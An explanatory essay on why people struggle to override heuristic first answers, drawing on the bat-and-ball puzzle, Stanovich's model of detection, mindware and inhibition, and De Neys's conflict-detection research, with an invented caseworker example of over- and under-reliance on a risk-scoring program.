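# Why people find it hard to override a heuristic response, and what this means for overriding algorithmic recommendations

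## What does it mean to override a heuristic response?

A heuristic response is the first answer that a quick, low-effort process produces. To override it is to replace it with another answer, usually after some slower thought. Psychologists have studied such overrides since the 1970s, mostly within dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds, roughly intuition and reflection. People who work on decision software use "override" to mean deciding against a program's recommendation. The practical worry is that people may accept a bad recommendation for the same reasons that they stick with a bad first answer.

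The standard example of a wrong first answer comes from a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents, and most people are wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat, at a dollar more, would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. Writing *x* for the price of the ball in dollars,

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,$$

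so 2*x* = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who introduced the bat-and-ball puzzle in 2002, thought its numbers lead people to the wrong answer of 10 cents. In the passage quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), they point out that $1.10 separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. On this account, people don't calculate anything. A later explanation is that people do the wrong calculation, by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 and stopping there. Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a cognitive scientist's commentary on a large follow-up by Andrew Meyer and Frederick, describes an experiment that supports the subtraction explanation, though Byrd would like to see methods that trace people's thinking as it happens before he considers the question settled.

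Inability to do the mathematics doesn't seem to be the main reason people miss the puzzle. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, noted that a moment's reflection is enough to expose the error, since the difference between $1.00 and 10 cents is 90 cents, not a dollar. He also tried a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents) and the numbers are more awkward, yet people miss this one far less often. Because 37 doesn't split into two convenient numbers, people have to work the answer out, and many of them can.

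Not everyone can get from "10 cents" to "5 cents", however. Frederick believed in 2005 that catching the error was as good as solving the problem, because nearly everyone who avoided "10 cents" went on to answer "5 cents". His later work with Meyer, 59 studies with more than 70,000 participants, suggests he was too optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces two of their versions, which use a total of $110 and a difference of $100. In one, Meyer and Frederick told people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still wrote $10. In the other, they gave the answer and asked people to enter the number 5 in the blank, and 23% got it wrong. Some of that 23% may have been joking or not reading, and the blogger would have liked a version with money at stake, though he doubted it would change much. Meyer and Frederick sort people into the reflective,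 who solve the puzzle at the first try, the careless, who correct themselves once they hear that 10 is wrong, and the "hopeless", who are unable or unwilling to correct themselves even then. So nearly everyone can check the answer, and most can probably solve the problem, but some people who answer "10 cents" would not get to "5 cents" however long they thought about it.

### Two types of processing

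Dual-process theorists explain the puzzle by saying that one kind of thinking produces "10 cents" and another kind is needed to reject it. The literature contains many versions of this idea, some of them vague, and critics have rightly complained about this. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accepted much of the criticism and reduced the distinction to a few defining features.

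Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs by itself once triggered. It needs little working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Frederick gives the example of a student recognising the maths teacher who has just walked into the classroom, which happens whether or not the student is clever, alert or interested. Evans and Stanovich count a variety of processes as Type 1, including emotional reactions, conditioned associations and rules practised until they run automatically.

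Type 2 processing needs working memory, and it makes hypothetical thought possible. For example, to test the answer "10 cents", one has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, work out what the bat would then cost, and compare the result with what the puzzle states, without confusing the supposition with the facts. Evans and Stanovich call this separation *cognitive decoupling*, and it takes effort to maintain. Some problems involve only Type 2 processing. As Frederick observes, no number springs to mind when people are asked for the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places, so they have no heuristic response to override.

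The popular names for the two types are "System 1" and "System 2". Both Evans and Stanovich came to discourage them, since the labels suggest two particular systems in the brain, when Type 1 processing at least is plainly the work of many. (Stanovich still uses the popular names in interviews, as does nearly everyone.)

These definitions don't include speed, even though the subject is often known as "thinking, fast and slow". Type 1 processing tends to be fast and Type 2 processing slow, but Evans and Stanovich treat this as a correlate, something that usually accompanies the distinction but isn't part of it. An algebra teacher who has set up hundreds of such equations may see "5 cents" at once, and that answer is both autonomous and correct. People can also do Type 2 reasoning hurriedly and casually. So neither an answer's speed nor its correctness is enough to show which type of processing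 produced it.

The bat-and-ball problem doesn't fit neatly into the division between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Byrd reports from the follow-up studies that people can often say how they got to "10 cents", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an intuition that arrives from nowhere. This doesn't refute Evans and Stanovich's account, because they don't make unconsciousness a defining feature of Type 1 processing. But if people subtract one number from the other in working memory, "10 cents" may be partly the product of lazy Type 2 processing. The term "heuristic response" is useful here because it covers any answer that comes first and takes little effort, whatever its exact origin.

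Some psychologists doubt that there are two types at all. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and that a single process could produce both. Evans and Stanovich's best reply comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Participants read, for example, that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and had to say whether it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It doesn't, but 71% said that it did. When an argument of the same faulty form concluded that some millionaires are not rich people, only 10% accepted it. Other experimenters put people under time pressure, or gave them something to remember while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell and belief influenced the answers more, whereas one would expect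 more guessing if the task had merely become harder.

That is decent evidence that people need time and working memory to keep their beliefs from influencing their answers. A single-process theorist can still reply that people short of these resources fall back on simpler rules. Evans and Stanovich reject this mainly because brain imaging and correlations with intelligence also seem to separate the two kinds of answer. The dispute matters less to the study of overriding than it might seem, because both camps accept that people revert to a low-effort answer when they can't or won't put in more effort.

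### The first answer as the default

The two types of processing might run side by side from the start and settle any disagreement at the end, as in a theory proposed by the psychologist Steven Sloman. Evans and Stanovich object that Type 1 processing is usually much quicker, so "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse" on every question. They also argue that working memory is too limited to take part in everything a person does.

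Their own view, which they share with Kahneman, is *default-interventionist*. Type 1 processing supplies an answer, and that answer stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes. Intervention is the exception, and tends to happen when a problem is difficult or new and the person cares enough to spend effort on it. On this view, somebody who writes "10 cents" never considered 5 cents.

People can also think about a first answer without overriding it. Evans and Stanovich describe people who choose the wrong cards in a well-known logic task and then justify their choice by appealing to the task's logic. This suggests that people can put effort into defending a first answer as easily as into testing it. To override a first answer successfully, a person has to notice that it may be wrong, know enough to work out a better one, and hold back the first answer in the meantime.

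In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich says that the vast majority of System 1 outputs, counted one by one, are "highly rational". People recognise faces, follow speech and steer round furniture all day without deliberating. Checking every one of these responses would be exhausting and would rarely change anything. Research has encouraged the impression that Type 1 processing is a defect, because experimenters deliberately choose problems on which the first answer fails, a point Stanovich concedes.

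Stanovich distinguishes the exceptions by the kind of environment the person is in. A *benign* environment contains cues that the person has practised using and that point to the right answer. In a *hostile* environment, the cues mislead, or other people have arranged them for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. The bat-and-ball puzzle is a small example of a hostile environment. Such situations are a minority, but they are the reason to learn to override heuristic responses, and some of them matter a good deal. Evans and Stanovich mention parents, who may judge how likely a danger to their children is by how vivid it seems.

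To study such situations, Frederick combined the bat-and-ball problem with two similar puzzles to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The intuitive answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the correct answer is 5 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, how long does it take to cover half the lake? The intuitive answer is 24 days, but the patch doubles on the last day, so the correct answer is 47 days. All three solutions are easy to follow once someone explains them.

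Frederick gave several reasons for thinking that people have to override a first answer to these puzzles to reach a better one. The wrong answers were overwhelmingly 10, 100 and 24. On some answer sheets he found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents", but never the reverse. People who answered "10 cents" guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%, presumably because the second group had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves.

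The test is short but hard. Among the 3,428 people who took it in Frederick's studies, most of them university students, 17% solved all three puzzles and 33% solved none. Average scores ranged from 2.18 out of 3 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to 0.57 at the University of Toledo. The bat-and-ball problem is the hardest of the three. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of participants solved it. Frederick meant the test to measure a person's ability or disposition to resist the first response that comes to mind, but the puzzles also require some skill with numbers.

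### Overriding a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, a classification or advice to a person who makes the final decision. In an invented case, a school phones a child-protection agency about a nine-year-old who has come to class hungry three times in a month. A caseworker enters the family's details into a program, which draws on the agency's records and returns a risk score of 4 out of 20 and a recommendation to close the report without a visit. If the caseworker sends someone anyway, she overrides the recommendation.

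Whether she also overrides a first answer of her own depends on what she was thinking when the score came up. Suppose she had already read the school's report and felt at once that somebody should visit. Sending a visitor then overrides the program, but she may only be sticking with her heuristic response, which she would have to give up to close the file. Now suppose she saw the 4 before she had read anything, and her first answer was "low risk, close it". Sending a visitor would then override both the program and her own heuristic response. An agency that logs only her final decision would record the same override in both cases.

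Overriding a recommendation can be a mistake, just as abandoning a first answer can. Researchers call it *over-reliance* when people accept wrong recommendations and *under-reliance* when they reject right ones. If the child did need a visit and the caseworker closed the file, she over-relied on the program. If the score had correctly been 17 and she had dismissed it because the mother sounded pleasant on the phone, she would have under-relied on it. Both terms describe how the decision compares with the correct one, however much thought went into it, so a caseworker can over-rely on a score even after an hour of careful reading.

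The caseworker's position also differs from that of someone solving the bat-and-ball problem. The puzzle contains everything needed to refute "10 cents" with one subtraction. She can't check a score of 4 that way. She would have to look in the file or draw on what she knows of the family, and even then she might not find out for months whether the advice was wrong. Some low-scoring families will turn out to need help even if the scores are accurate on average, because their risk is low but not zero.

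Accepting a recommendation may itself be a heuristic response, which would connect the two senses of "override." The score is on the screen, agreeing with it takes no effort, and agreeing has usually worked out, so the caseworker may accept "close it" by default, just as people accept "10 cents" in the puzzle. Research on the puzzle would then bear directly on her decision. But she might instead reason her way to accepting the score, through Type 2 processing, because the program draws on thousands of past cases, she has handled a few hundred, and her hunches have been wrong before. Or she may doubt the score and close the file anyway, because her agency makes her justify every departure in writing. The file looks the same in all three cases, but prompting her to question her first answer would address the cause only in the first.

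## What has to go right for an override to succeed?

People can give the wrong answer of "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle for different reasons. Some never suspect that it is wrong. Others suspect it but don't know how to set up the sum, or they lose track partway through and go back to 10 cents.

Keith Stanovich's account of overriding starts from differences like these. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, the Russian translation of a chapter he published in 2016, Stanovich (2020) lists three requirements. A reasoner has to detect that her first answer may be wrong. She has to have the stored rules, knowledge and strategies to build a better one, which Stanovich calls *mindware*, a word coined by the cognitive scientist David Perkins. And she needs enough mental capacity to hold the first answer back until she has worked out the better one. Psychologists call this holding back *inhibition*.

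Stanovich stresses inhibition because he thinks earlier accounts left it out. Kahneman and Frederick, for instance, suggested that more able people do better on these problems because they are more likely to know the relevant logical rules and to recognise when the rules apply. That explanation covers mindware and detection but not inhibition. A person can know the rule, see that it applies and still give in to the first answer, especially if the better one takes a while to work out.

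Unlike an ordinary intelligence test, these problems require people to detect for themselves that they need to think carefully. People taking an IQ test already know this, and the questions seldom contain a tempting wrong answer. The bat-and-ball puzzle does contain one, and people get no warning of it.

### Cognitive decoupling

Holding an answer back is tiring because it depends on cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich traces the idea to Alan Leslie, a psychologist who studied how people pretend. A girl pretending that a banana is a telephone has to think of it as a telephone without coming to believe that it is one. In Leslie's model, she copies her ordinary idea of the banana (the *primary representation*) and changes only the copy (the *secondary representation*). If she couldn't keep the two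 apart, she might start to believe that bananas are telephones.

Somebody who overrides a first answer does much the same thing. She has to stop believing that "the ball costs 10 cents" and only suppose it, and if her attention lapses halfway through the sum, she may start believing it again.

Stanovich conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, mainly measure how well people can keep thinking about an imagined situation. He also suggests that this evolved to take so much effort because creatures that spent too long in imagined situations would have lost touch with the real one. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and the rest of his account doesn't depend on it.

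### Capacity and disposition

A person who can keep up a supposition may still not bother to start one. Similarly, two diners may be equally good at arithmetic, yet only one adds up the bill. If a friend asked both to check it, they would probably do equally well.

Stanovich therefore divides Type 2 processing into two levels. The *algorithmic level* is a person's capacity to sustain decoupled thinking. The *reflective level* consists of their goals and thinking dispositions, such as a tendency to gather information before deciding. According to *Rationality and the reflective mind*, people detect a need to interrupt Type 1 processing at the reflective level, then do the sustained thinking at the algorithmic level. The diners differ only at the reflective level.

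An experiment that Evans and Stanovich describe fits this division. Participants of higher ability suppressed belief bias only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically. They presumably had the capacity already and needed a reason to use it. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that many classic biases are "quite independent of intelligence" when each participant sees only one version of a problem and can't compare it with another. These participants may also lack a reason to use their ability.

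The boundary between the two levels is not entirely clear. According to the *Review of Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, Stanovich seems to assign a function to the algorithmic mind alone if IQ tests measure that function. If so, the boundary depends partly on what the designers of IQ tests chose to include. Detection is also hard to place, since noticing that an answer is wrong may take some ability as well as the inclination to check. The distinction between what people can do and what they are disposed to do still holds, but it would be unwise to treat the two levels as separate parts of the mind.

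### From missing knowledge to habit

The three requirements also depend on one another. A person can't detect a conflict between her first answer and a rule she has never learned, and the better she knows the rule, the more easily she notices that it applies. To show this, Stanovich arranges people along a line according to how well they have learned the rule a problem requires. Four cut-offs, W, X, Y and Z, divide the line into five zones.

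A *base rate* is a group's share of a population. In *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, Burič (2023) used base-rate problems like this one. Someone draws a person at random from a sample of 995 dustmen and 5 lawyers, and that person is rich. Is the person more likely to be a dustman or a lawyer?

"Lawyer" comes to mind first. But suppose that half of all lawyers are rich, and only one dustman in a hundred. The sample should then contain about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 rich lawyers and 995 × 0.01 = 9.95 rich dustmen, so that

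$$P(\text{lawyer} \mid \text{rich}) = \frac{2.5}{2.5 + 9.95} \approx 0.20.$$

The rich person is about four times as likely to be a dustman because the sample contains so many dustmen. Burič's participants solved an average of 1.1 out of four such problems. When he changed the numbers to favour the stereotype, the average rose to 3.84.

| Position on the line | State of the rule | Conflict with the first answer | Likely result |
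|---|---|---|---|
| Left of W | Missing, or too weak to use | Cannot arise | Error |
| W to X | Learned | Goes unnoticed | Error |
| X to Y | Learned | Noticed, but inhibition fails | Error |
| Y to Z | Learned well | Noticed, and inhibition succeeds | Correct answer |
| Right of Z | Automatic | No override needed | Correct answer |

Suppose a student meets the dustmen problem at five points in her life. At fourteen she has never heard of base rates, which puts her to the left of W. She says "lawyer" because lawyers are rich and dustmen aren't, and she treats the 995 as a detail of the story. She has no other answer in mind to conflict with this one, so telling her to think harder would probably do little except make her more confident.

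At seventeen, she has passed a statistics course. She would get the problem right if it appeared on an exam under the heading "Base rates". But when she meets it in the middle of a quiz, she thinks of "lawyer" and nothing about that answer seems odd to her. She is between W and X, and Stanovich calls her mistake a detection error.

A year later she is between X and Y, and the 995 bothers her. She can see that it should affect her answer, and she starts to work out how many rich dustmen there might be. But she keeps picturing a man in an expensive suit and can't take seriously the idea of him emptying bins, so she gives up and says "lawyer". This time inhibition has failed. Stanovich places the experiments of the psychologist Wim De Neys in this zone. De Neys's group found that people who get such problems wrong sometimes show signs of having registered the conflict.

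By the end of an economics degree, she has moved to the zone between Y and Z. She still pictures the man in the suit, but she has the method ready. Half of 5 is two or three, and one per cent of 995 is about ten, so she says "dustman". She needs some effort to disregard the picture, but only briefly, because she no longer has to reconstruct the calculation.

After ten years as an actuary, she is to the right of Z. She sees 995 against 5 and immediately thinks "dustman". The base-rate rule has become part of her Type 1 processing, as other well-practised rules do, so she doesn't need to hold back a different response. She might answer as quickly as she did at fourteen.

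On this account, practice makes the student more likely to notice the conflict and shortens the time she has to hold "lawyer" back. People with modest working memory could therefore overcome some first answers by learning the right rule thoroughly, a more hopeful conclusion than inhibition alone would suggest.

But the line represents only how well someone has learned a rule. Two people who know a rule equally well may differ in how much they can keep in mind or in how tired they are, so Y, the cut-off between failure and success, must fall in different places for different people, and for the same person on different days. Stanovich also grants that learning a rule well and finding it easy to detect a conflict may be a single process, in which case his three requirements are less separate than they look in a list.

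Burič tested part of this model in an online survey of 196 adults. To measure how automatic a rule was for each person, he used problems that contain no tempting wrong answer and asked for two answers to each. People had to give the first answer within 5 or 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves little room for Type 2 processing. They had unlimited time for the second. He took a correct first answer as a sign that the rule was automatic, and a correct second answer as a sign that the person had at least learned it.

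To measure detection, he checked whether people were slower and less confident when they got problems like the dustmen one wrong than when they got ordinary problems right. If Stanovich is correct, people with more automatic rules should have been better at detecting the conflict.

People with more automatic rules solved somewhat more of the tempting problems (the correlation was 0.29 for base-rate problems). But only one of the four comparisons between automatic rules and detection showed a link, and it was weak. Burič concluded that his results gave the model little support.

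The result isn't decisive, partly for reasons Burič gives himself. His index of detection covers only the problems people got wrong, and people with the most automatic rules should get few of them wrong, so the index is least informative about the people who matter most. He also points out that although Stanovich expects conflict to be easiest to detect once the rule is automatic, the actuary has no conflict to detect if "dustman" is the only answer that occurs to her. Burič compared different people on a single occasion, and a better test would follow the same people as they learned a rule.

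### Five kinds of error

Stanovich sorts errors into five kinds by their cause. Three come from *miserly processing*, the tendency to use whichever way of thinking takes the least effort. The most powerful ways of thinking are slow, demand concentration and interfere with whatever else a person is doing, so people avoid them when an easier one seems good enough. The other two kinds of error come from mindware.

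The most miserly error is to default to Type 1 processing. The person knows enough to do better but sees no need to, and gives the first answer that comes to mind without engaging Type 2 processing at all. The student made this error at seventeen.

In an *override failure*, a person sees the need to override her first answer and tries to suppress it, but fails. Many dual-process theorists also use the term when no Type 2 processing took place, since the resulting answer is equally wrong. Stanovich reserves it for cases in which Type 2 processing took place but was insufficient. These include what most people would call failures of willpower, such as when a dieter eats cake while still trying to talk herself out of it.

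People can also think with some effort but too narrowly. Stanovich's name for this is "serial associative cognition with a focal bias". It means that a person reasons step by step from the one view of the problem that came to her first, and never sets up an alternative. The 2-4-6 task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, gives an idea of what this is like. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was only that the numbers increase. People tended to guess something much more specific, such as even numbers going up by two, and then proposed sets that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have told them more. (Stanovich counts this as a task that also calls for knowledge of how to test a hypothesis, so thin mindware may be partly to blame.)

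The bat-and-ball puzzle may produce errors of this narrow kind too, if people reach "10 cents" by doing one subtraction and stopping there.

The student's problem at fourteen is *missing mindware*. Stanovich mentions studies in which people with serious gambling problems lacked knowledge of probability, and others that connect poor financial knowledge with poor planning. *Contaminated mindware* is his term for a stored belief or rule that leads someone away from their own goals. A gambler who has learned that tails is "due" after five heads in a row has, as Stanovich says in the interview, "too much mindware—not too little".

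Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people much against contaminated mindware. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a post about Stanovich's work, cites a survey of a Canadian club for people with high IQs, in which 44% of members believed in astrology and 56% in extraterrestrial visitors. The club's members may not be typical of intelligent people, and the figures have no comparison group, but they do show that people with high IQs can hold such beliefs.

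Detection and inhibition improve a decision only if the mindware is sound, and the gambler's is contaminated. Suppose his first thought is that the coin could land either way. He then remembers his rule, sets that thought aside and bets on tails. He has doubted his first answer, drawn on stored knowledge and held the first answer back, but ended up with a worse one.

### The Linda problem

Few errors are override failures in Stanovich's strict sense, and he uses a problem by Amos Tversky and Kahneman to show why. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

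Most people choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combination can't be the more probable of the two. With *T* for "bank teller" and *F* for "feminist",

$$P(T \text{ and } F) = P(T) \times P(F \mid T) \le P(T).$$

If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers. Choosing the combination as more likely is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

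Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist and essayist, knew the right answer to the Linda problem, but in a 1991 book he described a voice in his head that kept insisting that Linda couldn't be a bank teller and that he should read the description again. Sloman, who thinks that the two types of processing run side by side, took this as a typical conflict between them. Gould probably did experience such a conflict, and giving in to the voice would have been an override failure.

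Gould was not a typical participant, though. Stanovich thinks that most people who choose the feminist bank teller have no such argument with themselves. They read the description, think it sounds like a feminist, and answer. Since they never try to suppress that answer, he classifies their error as a default to Type 1 processing.

Two experiments by De Neys, which Evans and Stanovich describe, are consistent with this. People who committed the conjunction fallacy answered faster than people who avoided it, and participants gave correct answers much less often when they had to keep something else in memory. We would expect quick wrong answers from people who never struggled, but they could also come from people who struggled briefly and gave up, or who registered a conflict without being able to report it. The experiments on conflict detection address that last possibility. Still, if Stanovich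 is even roughly right, urging people to resist their first answers will often be useless, because they don't notice a reason to resist them.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Stanovich also draws the process as a chain of questions. Does the person have the mindware for a better response? If so, does she detect the need to override her first one? If the better response isn't yet automatic, can she hold the first one back? If the answer to any of these questions is no, she gives her first response. The student said "lawyer" at fourteen, seventeen and eighteen, and nobody could have told from those responses alone which step had failed each time.

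Choosing a different problem helps only a little in separating the kinds of error. The Cognitive Reflection Test depends mostly on detection and inhibition, though skill with numbers and a habit of checking sums also help. The Linda and dustmen problems also require a good deal of knowledge, as do most problems in this field. Stanovich concludes that no single task isolates one kind of error. Knowledge is the easiest requirement to test separately, because researchers can ask people to work with percentages, for example, without tempting them towards a wrong answer.

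The "wrong" answer is sometimes defensible. Stanovich acknowledges in the interview that problems like Linda's leave people freer than an IQ test does to interpret the question. A person who takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist" may reasonably think the other option more probable. The dustmen problem has a similar weakness. Dustmen outnumber lawyers by 199 to 1, so "dustman" is the better answer only if lawyers are less than 199 times as likely as dustmen to be rich. Somebody who believes that half of all lawyers are rich, but only one dustman in a thousand, should expect 2.5 rich lawyers and about one rich dustman in a group of 5 lawyers and 995 dustmen, and should answer "lawyer".

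A wrong answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. Burič's problems with no tempting wrong answer can show whether a person has learned the rule. If she has learned it very well, her mistake on a tempting problem probably comes more from a failure of detection or inhibition than from ignorance. Meyer and Frederick did the detecting for people by telling them that 10 was wrong. The "careless" participants needed only this to correct their answer, so they presumably already had the knowledge and capacity. The "hopeless" ones lacked something else, but the result doesn't show whether it was arithmetic, working memory or willingness to try.

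The remedy depends on why the override failed. A lesson on base rates would have helped the student at fourteen. At seventeen she had already had the lesson, and a hint that "lawyer" might be wrong could have been enough. At eighteen she had noticed the problem without a hint, and might have solved it with pencil and paper instead of keeping the numbers in her head.

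## Do people notice when their first answer is wrong?

De Neys and his colleagues have concluded that many people who get reasoning problems wrong do register a problem with their first answer, even though they go on to give it. The evidence comes from signs of doubt, such as hesitating over an answer or feeling slightly less sure of it than usual. People can have these doubts without being able to say why, so they may report that nothing seemed odd about an answer even when they hesitated over it.

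### Two versions of one problem

In 2008, De Neys and Glumicic gave people problems like this one. Of the 1,000 participants in a study, 995 are nurses and 5 are doctors. The researchers pick one at random, a man called Paul. He is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken, takes an interest in politics and puts a lot of time into his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

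Paul sounds like a doctor, so people tend to answer that he is one. But if his description fits 40% of doctors and 2% of nurses, then by the same reasoning as in the dustmen problem, the study should contain 2 doctors like Paul and about 20 nurses like him. The chance that he is a doctor is therefore only about 9%.

Suppose the description stays the same but the numbers are swapped, so that the study has 995 doctors and 5 nurses. We would then expect 398 of the doctors and 0.1 of a nurse to be like Paul, so he is almost certainly a doctor.

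The first version is a *conflict problem*, because the description and the numbers support different answers. The second is a *no-conflict problem*, because both support "doctor". Somebody who ignores the numbers is in effect solving the same problem twice, so she should say "doctor" equally quickly and confidently both times. If she takes longer to say it when there are only 5 doctors, the numbers must have affected her.

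De Neys and Glumicic found that people did take longer. They had also asked participants to think aloud, and Franssens and De Neys report that the participants almost never mentioned the numbers, so they seemed to have overlooked them. De Neys and Glumicic concluded from the whole pattern that people have little difficulty detecting such conflicts.

Other measures gave similar results. In a brain-imaging study by De Neys, Vartanian and Goel, a region associated with detecting conflict was more active when people gave the stereotyped answer to conflict problems than when they answered no-conflict problems. A second region, associated with inhibition, became more active when they gave the answer the numbers favoured. We would expect this pattern if nearly everyone detected the conflict but only some people then held back the stereotype. However, brain regions have more than one function, so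 activity in a region is weak evidence that a particular process took place. Researchers have also found signs of conflict in skin conductance and confidence ratings. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which can show changes within a fraction of a second, and reported that sensitivity to conflict appears early.

People other than nurses and doctors show the effect too. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews studies of many tasks, including one in which people choose between two trays of marbles and win a prize if they draw a red one. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red (a 10% chance), and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red (a 9% chance). People often choose the large tray anyway because it has more red marbles. In the no-conflict version, the large tray has 11 red marbles,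 so it is the better choice.

Across such tasks, people who give the tempting wrong answer typically take longer and feel less confident than they do on the matching no-conflict problems. This remains true when experimenters hurry them or make them remember something else at the same time, so the effect probably requires little Type 2 processing. De Neys cites a few studies that failed to find the effect.

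These results show that the numbers influence people who seem to have ignored them, but not that these people know their answer is wrong or could give the better one. A person who takes a little longer to say "doctor" may only have a faint sense that the problem is harder than it looks. A group's average can also rise even when some members show no sign of conflict.

### When detection fails

In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) looked at individuals as well as averages. They also proposed a three-stage model in which people can go wrong either by failing to detect a conflict or by failing to do anything useful about it.

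In the first stage, the problem brings one or more answers to mind through Type 1 processing. Some come faster and more easily than others. For example, "doctor" usually comes before "nurse". In the second stage, the person may detect a conflict between these answers. If she does, she moves on to more serious Type 2 processing in the third stage. Otherwise, she accepts the quickest answer after a cursory check.

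This extra thinking can take two forms. In *rationalisation*, she looks for reasons to keep her first answer. She might tell herself that no nurse could afford a house in that suburb. In *decoupling*, she sets "doctor" aside and considers "nurse", perhaps by asking how many of 995 nurses might live somewhere nice. Both take effort, but only decoupling lets her consider "nurse" fairly.

People take 10 to 25 seconds to answer problems like Paul's and spend much of that time reading, which makes small delays hard to measure. Pennycook and colleagues therefore shortened the problems. In their first experiment, 62 students answered 132 problems. Each problem named two groups, such as nannies and politicians, then described a person with one trait, such as "kind", and then gave the number of people in each group.

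On no-conflict problems, the students answered in 0.70 seconds on average. On conflict problems, they took 1.10 seconds to give the stereotyped answer and 1.26 seconds to give the *base-rate answer*, the one that fit the numbers. Pennycook and colleagues attribute the delay before stereotyped answers to detecting the conflict and then rationalising, and the longer delay before base-rate answers to decoupling.

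Students varied widely around the averages. Of the 58 whose times could be compared, 10 were no slower to give the stereotyped answer when it conflicted with the base rates. These 10 chose the base-rate answer on only 5.8% of conflict problems, while the others chose it on 48.7%. The same 10 gave the plainly wrong answer about as often on no-conflict problems (5.4%), so even their few base-rate answers may have been slips. They seem to have missed the conflict. Another 14 students slowed down by a tenth of a second or less, and they too gave few base-rate answers.

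In a second experiment, half of the students saw much less lopsided numbers, of about 700 to 300.

| | About 700 to 300 | About 995 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate answers to conflict problems | 28% | 49% |
| Extra time before a stereotyped answer | 0.12 seconds | 0.60 seconds |
| Extra time before a base-rate answer | 0.69 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| Students who showed no delay before stereotyped answers | 8 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

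People were much less responsive to the conflict when the numbers were less extreme, but those who chose the base-rate answer took about as long as before. This is good evidence that detecting a conflict and decoupling from a first answer are separate steps. It also limits De Neys and Glumicic's conclusion, because people outside the laboratory rarely have odds as extreme as 199 to 1 to alert them.

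The order of the information matters too. In the first three experiments, the students saw the numbers last. When Pennycook and colleagues put the trait last, base-rate answers to conflict problems fell from 58% to 37% with the extreme numbers and from 46% to 18% with the moderate ones. The delay also became smaller before stereotyped answers and larger before base-rate answers, though most of these differences were too uncertain to rely on separately.

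The timings can be interpreted in other ways. Jonathan Evans, who helped to develop the default-interventionist view, suggested that some people may start with a stronger leaning towards stereotypes and give their preferred answer faster. Pennycook and colleagues accept that this could explain why the most biased students slowed down least, but it can't easily explain why changing the numbers affected one delay and not the other. The label "rationalisation" is more doubtful, since nobody observed the students rationalising, and a delay of four-tenths of a second, though long enough to waver between two answers, is hardly long enough to construct a defence of one.

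People also miss conflicts on problems other than these rapid ones. In Mevel and colleagues' study of the marble trays, 44% of participants were at least as confident when they chose wrongly as when they solved the no-conflict version. Pennycook and colleagues think that people still detect the conflict more often than not on simple problems, and that most people who get these wrong therefore fail to inhibit their first answer. On harder problems, such as the card task that people often fail before justifying their choices, the right answer may never come to mind, so there is no conflict to detect.

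This is compatible with Stanovich's view that few errors are override failures, because he uses that term only when a person tries to suppress her first answer and can't. Somebody who says "doctor" half a second late, feeling slightly less sure than usual, may not have tried to suppress that answer. She has detected the conflict in De Neys's sense without recognising it as a reason to think again.

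### The feeling of rightness

A faint doubt doesn't always lead to more thinking. Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, has proposed that this depends on the *feeling of rightness* that comes with a first answer, which is a sense of how likely the answer is to be correct. When the feeling is strong, people stop and give the answer, but when it is weak, they tend to keep thinking and may change their minds.

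How sure people feel of an answer depends largely on how easily it came to mind. This would explain why people miss the bat-and-ball puzzle more often than the banana-and-bagel puzzle. "10 cents" comes easily, so people feel sure of it and stop there, whereas no answer to the second puzzle feels right enough to settle for.

Conflict seems to act on the same feeling. Pennycook and colleagues cite experiments by Thompson and Johnson in which conflict weakened people's feeling of rightness, and a weaker feeling led to more thinking afterwards. If that is how it works, a person can respond to a conflict without identifying it, as long as she feels less certain than usual and cares enough to do something about it.

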